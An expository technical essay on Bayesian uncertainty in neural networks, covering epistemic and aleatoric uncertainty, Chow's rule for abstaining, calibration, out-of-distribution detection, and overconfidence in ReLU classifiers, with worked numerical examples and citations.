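# Bayesian uncertainty as a source of robustness in learned systems

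## Posterior uncertainty and how a model uses it to abstain

Bayesian machine learning uses probabilities to describe the unknown settings of a model. Ordinary training of a neural network searches for one good set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, and it predicts by averaging over them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) credits the first development of this approach to David MacKay, who in 1992 gave a practical Bayesian form of the standard training method, and to Radford Neal, who in 1995 applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a technique for drawing samples from a complicated distribution, to network weights.

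Several sets of weights may fit the training data equally well but give different answers on a new input. That disagreement is a sign that the training data didn't determine the answer. A system can respond by declining to answer, which is why posterior uncertainty is appealing for safety.

### A giraffe among cats and dogs

Take an image classifier whose training set holds only photographs of cats and dogs, and show it a giraffe. The example comes from *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, an overview written for safety researchers, and the reply one would want is "neither". An ordinary classifier cannot give that reply. Its last step converts one raw score per class into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

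$$p(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_{\text{dog}}}}{e^{s_{\text{dog}}}+e^{s_{\text{cat}}}}$$

The two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. They depend only on the gap between the two scores, and a gap of 4.6 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99%. Training did not fix the size of that gap for giraffes. If long legs raise the dog score, the model may classify a giraffe as a dog with more confidence than it has for any real dog.

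Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the same problem with a zip-code reader that is given an image of a squashed bug on an envelope and must spread its probability over the ten digits. Adding an eleventh class for "none of the above" is of limited help, because the class needs training examples and nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a digit. They also distrust the scores on ordinary inputs, because training aims at accurate outputs and gives no firm reason to think a score of 99.9% is more reliable than one of 95%. They concede in a note that the usual training objective penalises confident errors to some extent, but only on the training data.

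### Prior, posterior and predictive average

Write $w$ for one complete set of weights, which amounts to one hypothesis about how pictures map to labels, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The *prior* $p(w)$ is the probability of each hypothesis before the data arrive. The *likelihood* $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that hypothesis $w$ assigns to the labels in the training set; for independent examples it is a product with one factor per example. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in:

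$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posterior sum to 1. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the model averages the predictions of all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the *predictive average*:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

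In practice one draws a number of weight sets from the posterior and takes the plain mean of their predictions.

A toy example shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose every dog in the training set has long legs, hanging ears and short whiskers, and every cat has short legs, upright ears and long whiskers. One hypothesis classifies the animals by legs, another by ears and a third by whiskers, and each assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training photograph. A fourth assigns each label a probability of 0.5. After ten photographs, the first three hypotheses each have a likelihood of 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, and the fourth has a likelihood of 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. If all four started with equal priors, the first three are still equally probable, and each is about 900 times as probable as the fourth.

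The training photographs leave the odds among the three hypotheses unchanged. All three give identical probabilities to every training label, so more photographs of the same kind would not separate them. They disagree about the giraffe. The hypothesis that uses legs gives a 0.99 probability of dog, the one that uses ears gives 0.01 because the ears are upright, and the one that uses whiskers gives 0.50 because the whiskers are out of view. The predictive average is 0.50. Ordinary training would have settled on one of the three, and if that were the legs hypothesis, it would have reported 99% dog.

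In this example, the model's uncertainty depends on the prior and on disagreement between the hypotheses. The prior determines which hypotheses are considered. If it had given zero probability to hypotheses that rely on ears and whiskers, the Bayesian model would have been just as sure of the dog as the ordinary one. Disagreement matters because no hypothesis has a giraffe among its possible answers. All of them are wrong about the unfamiliar animal, and the model can detect it only indirectly, through the differences between their answers. If every plausible hypothesis relied on legs, averaging would change nothing. For a large network, nobody can compute the integral exactly, and Rudner and Toner point out that an approximation loses whatever guarantee the exact calculation carries.

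### Two kinds of uncertainty, measured in bits

An average of 0.50 can also arise from a badly blurred photograph, for which any sensible hypothesis would assign equal probability to cat and dog. Uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data is *aleatoric*, and it would remain even if we knew which hypothesis was right. Uncertainty about which hypothesis is right is *epistemic*, and in principle more data reduces it.

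The usual way to separate the two relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over labels it is

$$H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is 0 bits when one label is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. The total uncertainty of a prediction then splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y\mid x,w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

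The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the entropy of each hypothesis's prediction, averaged over the hypotheses. The remaining term is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from learning the parameters. It cannot be negative because, as *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes, Jensen's inequality implies that the entropy of the average prediction is never smaller than the average of the entropies.

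Three posterior samples are enough to see the split at work. Each row below gives three sampled probabilities for "dog".

| Input | Probabilities of "dog" | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.003 |
| Giraffe | 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.387 | 0.613 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

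For the giraffe, the two confident samples have an entropy of 0.081 bits each and the undecided one has 1 bit. The mean entropy is 0.387 bits, and subtracting it from the total of 1 bit leaves about 0.61 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The blurred photograph has the same average prediction and the same total entropy, but its mutual information is zero because learning which hypothesis is right would not reduce the uncertainty.

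A network with a single set of weights makes only one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) states this explicitly for its own baseline, where the samples collapse to one point and the epistemic term is zero by construction. Such a network can still output a probability of 50%, but that output doesn't distinguish an ambiguous picture from an unfamiliar one.

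For regression, where the answer is a number, the corresponding method splits the variance. Each hypothesis predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the class of models and the features available. For example, the uncertainty caused by a blurred photograph is irreducible for a classifier that receives only that photograph, but a classifier that can take a second picture can reduce it. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also comes from the model, so it can be wrong. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition* gives a condition, higher-order calibration, under which the estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty on average over a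 group of inputs that the model treats alike. This does not guarantee that the estimate is correct for any single input.

Mutual information also has critics. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several formal defects, including that the measure does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. A posterior spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 gives only about 0.28 bits, whereas one split equally between two hypotheses that assign probability 1 to opposite answers gives the full 1 bit. Gillis and Trappenberg, citing 2023 work by Wimmer and colleagues, report that the score is also low when hypotheses differ but none makes a confident prediction. For example, sampled probabilities of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 give only 0.04 bits.

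Mutual information can be defended as a narrower measure of how much clearer the label would become if the right hypothesis were known. This is the right quantity for choosing which pictures to label next, but the measure's defects matter more when it is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *An Isotropic Approach* also cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain appreciable noise. Instead of mutual information, it splits the variance of each label's probability, which for the giraffe gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. Other approaches compare the samples pair by pair. Gillis and Trappenberg favour a bounded version of that comparison on structural grounds but say it has not yet been systematically tested, so mutual information remains the default.

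### Chow's rule

A system needs more than a measure of uncertainty to decide when to abstain. In the classical treatment, Chow (1957) framed machine character recognition as a decision problem and assigned weights to the different kinds of error, to rejection and to correct recognition.

In the simplest version a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $d$. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely class. Answering with that class has an expected cost of $1-p$, and answering with any other class costs more. Abstaining costs $d$ for certain. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when $1-p\le d$, which is to say

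$$p\ge 1-d.$$

If a wrong diagnosis is twenty times as bad as a referral to a specialist, the relative cost of a referral is $d=0.05$, and the system should answer only when its top probability is at least 95%. With general costs $c$ for a correct answer, $r$ for a rejection and $e$ for an error, the same comparison gives a threshold of $(e-r)/(e-c)$. This threshold makes sense when $e > r > c$, the ordering that *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) states. In a two-class problem, $d$ must also be below 0.5. Otherwise the rule would never reject anything, because the top probability is always at least 0.5.

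The rule for abstaining doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

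If a model's probabilities are correct, its error rate limits how often it abstains. Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived this limit for two classes in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. If the model rejects inputs when its confidence is below a threshold $t$, each rejected input had a chance of error above $1-t$, so the rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejection divided by $1-t$. For example, a classifier that errs on 2% of inputs when forced to answer will reject at most 40% of them at a threshold of 95%.

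With $d=0.05$, the rule returns "dog" for the clear photograph in the table and abstains on both the giraffe and the blurred photograph. It treats the last two alike because it uses only the predictive average. The epistemic part of the uncertainty helps afterwards in deciding whether to gather new training data or take a sharper picture. A system that thresholds mutual information instead would flag the giraffe but accept the blurred photograph, and its label for that photograph would be a guess. Such a threshold is suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not to avoiding errors in general.

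### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's argument assumes that the probabilities are exact. Suppose the model reports a top probability of 0.99 when its true chance of being right on that input is $q$. Under the rule it still answers, and the expected loss is $1-q$. If the input is a giraffe, $q$ is zero because neither available label is correct, so the system incurs the full loss of an error when abstaining would have limited the loss to 0.05. A threshold on the reported probability cannot detect this, and the model would still answer if the threshold were raised to 0.98.

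Smaller errors in the estimated probabilities also make abstention less effective. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, covering five classes such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. With both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at rejection rates up to 20%. The measured gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they tuned the thresholds on the test pixels, which favours a rule with five thresholds over a rule with one. The theoretical result does not depend on that gain. However,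 separate thresholds help only where labelled examples reveal the errors in the probabilities, so they cannot help with giraffes, for which there are no labelled examples.

Chow's rule requires a strong form of *calibration*. In the ordinary sense, a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In Rudner and Toner's example, if a classifier assigns some eye scans an 80% probability of retinal disease, eight in ten of those scans should show disease. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. The result is sensitive to the choice of bins, and it does not reward a model for being informative. If half the patients are ill, a model that answers 50% to every scan is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish ill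 patients from healthy ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, and the negative log-likelihood penalise both miscalibration and uninformative predictions.

Heng and Soh (2025) proved a modern version of Chow's result in *Know When to Abstain*. If the top probability equals the true chance of being correct at each input, then ranking inputs by top probability is the best way to decide which ones to answer. This condition is stricter than calibration, which only requires confidence to match accuracy on average over inputs with the same confidence. Suppose a classifier reports 99% confidence on each of 10,000 pictures and is right on 9,900 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, but the 100 errors could all be giraffes. The classifier would then be as confident about the giraffes, which it always gets wrong, as about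 the cats and dogs, which it always gets right.

Adjusting the scores after training does not solve this. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. With two classes, this does not change how inputs rank by confidence, so a giraffe that ranked above most dogs still does. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that these adjustments improve calibration on familiar data but may leave the model confidently wrong when the data change.

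### Three threats, and two ways to withstand them

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, which make different demands on a model. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Heng and Soh give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and then shown paintings of cats, and Rudner and Toner describe a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that encounters snow in Boston. Under *semantic shift*, the model receives inputs that belong to none of the known classes, as with the giraffe. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. If the system flags uncertain inputs, the attacker can also search for an alteration that avoids being flagged.

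*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) observes that research on abstention developed in separate areas. Classical work following Chow rejects likely errors on data similar to the training data, while work on out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs from new classes. A deployed system encounters both, along with inputs from known classes that look different from the training data, and its user cares about the total number of errors.

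What counts as robust also depends on the input. A painted cat has a correct label, so the best outcome is for the model to find it. Abstaining is a tolerable second best, though a system that abstained on every painting would be safe but not very useful. The giraffe has no correct label, so the model should abstain. A cat photograph with a few altered pixels still shows a cat, and the defender benefits whether the model labels it correctly or abstains. Bayesian averaging might help with either kind of robustness, by making answers more accurate or by making uncertainty visible, but success at one is no evidence of success at the other. A model can lose much of its accuracy on paintings and still be robust in the sense of showing its uncertainty, if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

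A fair test of abstention needs two numbers, because a system can avoid all errors by never answering. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and, if the uncertainty scores are informative, also raises selective risk.

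Tests of detection usually report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.003, 0.05 and 0.40 bits and three unfamiliar ones score 0.02, 0.30 and 0.61. The unfamiliar picture has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

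AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes methods easy to compare but hides how many alarms will be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector, at some threshold, catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, then among 10,000 inputs it flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 990 familiar ones, so eleven out of twelve alarms are false. An AUROC is also specific to the pair of data sets used to measure it. A common benchmark trains a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tests whether it can detect pictures of house numbers. A high score on that test is weak evidence that a model trained on pictures of dogs would detect a wolf.

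## Proofs about uncertainty far from the training data

The answer for the giraffe was undecided because the three surviving hypotheses disagreed about it. Bayes' rule does not guarantee such disagreement. It determines how observations change a prior, so where the observations have no bearing, the uncertainty stays as it was in the prior. For some simple models the posterior has an exact formula, so we can work out when they will be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

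### Two models and one observation

The most favourable case is Gaussian process regression. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how much an observation at one reveals about the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

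$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which ties nearby values closely together and leaves distant ones almost independent. The length scale $\ell$ sets what counts as near. Before any data arrive, the variance is $k(x,x)=1$ at every input.

If the observations carry Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

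$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_*,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains those between $x_*$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. The training labels do not appear. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie.

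With a single training point, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula for the variance becomes $1-k^2/1.01$, where $k$ is the kernel value between the new input and the training point. At the training point, $k=1$ and the variance is about 0.01. At distance 1, $k^2$ is 0.37 and the variance is 0.64. At distance 3, $k^2$ is about 0.0001 and the variance is back to its prior value of 1.00, because the observation gives almost no information about inputs that far away.

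In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) explain why this kernel is suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. They rewrite the reduction in variance as a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. That sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every data point and adds them up to estimate how common each kind of input is. Roughly, the model's variance at the new input is a constant minus the density of training inputs there.

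A linear model through the origin follows Bayes' rule just as strictly. Its hypotheses are the functions $f(x)=wx$, where the slope $w$ has a prior variance of 1. One observation at $x=1$, with the same noise, reduces the slope's variance to $1/101$, or about 0.0099. The variance of the prediction at $x$ is therefore $x^2/101$. The table compares the two models after the same observation.

| Posterior variance at | x = 0 | x = 1 (observed) | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
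|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential Gaussian process | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Line through the origin | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The linear model's variance is lowest at $x=0$, where it has no data, because every line in the model passes through the origin. At $x=3$ its variance is less than a tenth of the Gaussian process's. The inference is correct in both models. If the true function is a line through the origin, the linear model's low variance is justified, and the Gaussian process's is higher than necessary because that model doesn't use this fact. If the true function bends after $x=1$, the linear model's prediction at $x=3$ is wrong despite its low variance.

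D'Angelo and Henning give an extreme case of this. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generates the data within some bounded range. The data soon rule out $h$, so uncertainty about the function vanishes everywhere, including at inputs far outside that range. If the two functions differ by 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 1, the odds in favour of $g$ after twenty observations are typically about 22,000 to 1, and they are the same a million units from the data as in the middle of it.

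The problem is not limited to priors with two functions. Even a neural network that can represent almost any function may be too certain far from the training data if its prior gives too little weight to functions that fit the data and differ elsewhere.

### Infinitely wide networks

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of an ordinary neural network, so a critic could blame a disappointing result on the approximation. D'Angelo and Henning avoid this problem by studying networks of infinite width. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it. If the weights have independent zero-mean priors with variance inversely proportional to the width, the central limit theorem makes that sum Gaussian as the width grows. Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer then becomes a Gaussian process, and later work extended the result to deeper networks. The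 exact variance formula then applies, with a kernel that depends on the *activation function*, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.

The most common activation function has long been the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For one hidden layer its kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

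where $k_0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,x^{\top}x'/d$ for inputs with $d$ components, $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is $k_0(x,x')/\sqrt{k_0(x,x)k_0(x',x')}$, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the prior variances of the weights and offsets.

This kernel lacks both properties that made the squared-exponential kernel useful. Its prior variance changes with the input. With $d=1$ and both prior variances equal to 1, it is $1.5+x^2/2$, or 1.5 at the origin and 51.5 at $x=10$. Its covariance also depends on more than the distance between inputs. One observation at $x=1$ removes 66% of the prior variance at $x=4$ but only 23% at $x=-2$, although both points are three units away. The comparison with density estimation therefore fails, and D'Angelo and Henning find no other principled reason to expect the variance to track the training inputs.

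Their experiments agree with this. They trained models on twenty points from two clusters in the plane, and on fifty points from two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain at the centre of the rings and in the gap between them. The ReLU kernel fitted the training data well but was not uncertain in those places. Two other kinds of network did better on one or both data sets. One uses cosine activations, which produce a kernel whose main term has the squared-exponential form. The other uses radial basis functions, bumps that fade with distance from a centre. Its kernel approximates the same form for inputs that are not too large, but its uncertainty fades again far from the origin.

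D'Angelo and Henning sampled the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the maps of uncertainty resembled those of the infinite networks even at moderate widths. In one comparison, they changed only whether the prior variance of the weights shrank with width. Both versions fitted the data, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

All of this work was in one or two dimensions. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, a shorter workshop version of the analysis, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledged that computing demands had limited them to small problems. In the longer paper, D'Angelo and Henning also trained exact Gaussian processes on 1,000 MNIST images of two handwritten digits at a time, and tested whether the variance could separate those digits from the other eight and from pictures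 of clothing. The table gives averages over the pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

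The squared-exponential kernel no longer has an advantage. On the other digits nearly all the kernels score about the same, given a spread of roughly 0.06 between tasks, and on clothing the ReLU kernel scores higher than every squared-exponential one. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to distance in pixel space being a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. Some unfamiliar images lie closer to the training images than some genuine test digits do, so no length scale separates them. The uncertainty of ReLU networks has no general justification as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but on this test it worked about as well as squared-exponential uncertainty, which is justified in low dimensions.

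### The claimed trade-off with generalisation

D'Angelo and Henning argue that a prior that helps a model generalise may also remove its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a sine wave with 35 training points spread over about two periods. A squared-exponential kernel gives high variance outside that range. A periodic kernel, which encodes the fact that the function repeats, gives better predictions at held-out points, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, though the spreads around these averages overlap. It also keeps the variance low at any distance from the data, because two inputs a whole number of periods apart have a kernel value of 1. One observation therefore reduces the variance to 0.01 at every repetition of that point.

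The paper supports the example with a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits a model's expected error on new data from the training distribution. The bound is tighter when the training error is lower and the posterior is closer to the prior. A narrow prior that already resembles the true function helps with both, but broad uncertainty outside the training data requires a prior that covers many functions.

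Whether this is a problem depends on what the uncertainty is for. D'Angelo and Henning treat an input as out-of-distribution if it is improbable under the training distribution or lies outside it. The periodic model fails by that standard because it doesn't flag $x=100$. But if the wave continues, the model's answer at $x=100$ is correct, and under Chow's rule it should answer. The model is confidently wrong only if the wave stops somewhere. A true prior therefore doesn't hurt a system that abstains to avoid errors, but the system is at risk when its designers assume a regularity holds beyond the range where they have reason to believe it.

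The digit experiments give little support to a general trade-off between accuracy and detection. Increasing the length scale from 1 to 5 improved detection on both tests without reducing accuracy. Comparing the ReLU kernel with the squared-exponential kernel at length scale 5 does show a trade-off for clothing, where the less accurate kernel detects better, but not for the other digits. D'Angelo and Henning claim only that the two goals can conflict, and the sine-wave example is enough to show that.

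### Why ReLU classifiers grow more confident with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when a ReLU classifier is trained in the ordinary way, its confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin along almost any straight line.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries and applies one such function in each. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. Within that region, every class score changes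 at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rates in some region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, one score's lead over all the others grows without limit. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it reaches 5 after ten units and 10 after twenty, which correspond to confidences of 99.3% and 99.995%.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it only makes the gap grow more slowly.

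Hein and colleagues also proved that some classifiers avoid the problem. A classifier whose scores are sums of radial bumps around the training points approaches equal probabilities for all classes far away, because every bump fades to zero. Suppose there are ten classes, the bumps have the form $e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$, and the bump heights for any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Every class then has a probability between 9% and 11% once the nearest training point is more than 2.7 units away. This classifier has a single set of weights, so its low confidence comes from the shape of its functions and not from averaging over a posterior.

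The theorem covers ReLU and a few close relatives. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that it does not automatically extend to smoother activation functions. In their measurement, a network using GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, diverged on both sides, although one would expect from a single GELU unit that the network would flatten out on one side.

### What a Gaussian over the weights changes

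Two years after the ReLU result, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution and asked what happens along the same path. For two classes, let $m$ be the mean of the score gap and $v$ its variance under that distribution. Averaging over the weights gives approximately

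$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

In the outermost region the mean gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The variance grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so its square root also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The two effects cancel, and $z$ settles at a constant instead of growing forever. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limiting confidence stays below 1. They also showed that it is enough to put the Gaussian on the last layer of weights, in which case the bound is

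$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z(\alpha x)|}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-B}},\qquad B=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their variance in the direction where they vary least.

A confidence below 1 may still be far too high. Suppose the mean gap grows by 0.5 per unit, as before. If its standard deviation also grows by 0.5 per unit, the confidence settles at about 83%. If the standard deviation grows by only 0.1 per unit, the confidence settles at 99.97%, and a system that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 95% would answer on every distant input.

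The theorem also depends less on Bayesian inference than the paper's title suggests. Kristiadi and colleagues say that the Gaussian need not be a posterior. Any Gaussian with some spread in every direction satisfies the theorem's conditions, even one chosen without looking at the data. The proof therefore shows that random variation in the weights limits confidence far from the training data, but not that Bayes' rule produces the right amount of variation.

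The experiments used a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the weights that ordinary training finds. Its prior variance was chosen partly by rewarding low confidence on noise images, so the method relied partly on examples of unfamiliar data. A classifier for two hard-to-separate classes of CIFAR-10 photographs was tested on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. With ordinary training, its confidence on these images was 98.9% and the AUROC was 0.11. The last-layer approximation lowered confidence to 50.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.995. It also lowered average confidence on familiar photographs from 96% to 76%.

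Their proof does not cover more than two classes, and experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise inputs multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method was only 17% confident when trained on CIFAR-10 but 99.9% confident when trained on MNIST. Its AUROC on MNIST was below 0.1, meaning it was usually more confident on noise than on digits. A richer approximation over all layers reduced the confidence on MNIST to 56%.

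Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to how fast the variance grows. The variance must grow faster than $\alpha^2$ for the predicted probabilities to approach equality. They added a Gaussian process made of infinitely many ReLU units, placed at regular intervals outwards from the origin, whose variance grows as $\alpha^3$. The value of $z$ then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so an input a hundred times as far away has roughly a tenth of the log-odds. The process adds almost no variance near the origin, where the data lie, and leaves the mean prediction unchanged, so it can be added to a network after training.

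This version gives the guarantee that the earlier one lacked, and it covers any number of classes. But the added uncertainty comes from the prior, and the training data have almost no effect on it. It grows with distance from the data because its designers specified that it should.

### Does epistemic uncertainty measure ignorance?

Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the uncertainty that more data can remove and that mutual information measures. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that these two descriptions can contradict each other.

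The counterexample has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin $J$. Every training input is 0, with a random label unrelated to $J$, while the label at input 1 equals $J$. A training set of any size therefore contains no information about $J$, and the mutual information between $J$ and the label at input 1 stays at 1 bit. All of the uncertainty about that label is epistemic by the standard measure but not by the standard definition, because more training data never reduces it. It is not aleatoric either, since a single observation at input 1 removes it.

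The earlier example of cats and dogs has the same problem, because more photographs of them could never distinguish the hypothesis about legs from the one about ears. To address this, Young divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only data from a different source would reduce. A small overlap removes the uncertainty only slowly. If the label at input 1 matches $J$ only 90% of the time, and one training example in a thousand comes from input 1, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 examples.

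Many practitioners would reply that by "reducible" they only meant "reducible by some data". Young accepts that this reading is consistent but points out that systems for choosing new training data often act on the stronger reading, and respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples of the same kind. The counterexample is less troubling for robustness than it sounds, because the flaw is in the definition of epistemic uncertainty and not in the exact posterior. However large the training set, the posterior gives both answers equal probability at input 1, and the system abstains.

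Young's results on deep ensembles are more damaging. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starting points, and many systems estimate epistemic uncertainty from their disagreement. In the noisy version of the two-input problem, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, and their estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end because all the networks had learned the same correct, undecided prediction. A system that relied on disagreement would therefore not abstain, although one that applied Chow's rule to that prediction still would.

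The second result is that, in linear models with more weights than training examples, the ensemble's variance equals the exact posterior variance multiplied by $(a/\tau)^2$, where $a$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $\tau$ is the scale of the prior. Doubling the starting scale therefore makes the estimate four times as large on the same data. The factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the posterior does, and its AUROC as a detector would be unaffected. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of ignorance is therefore too strong for this case, although an absolute threshold on the variance would be wrong.

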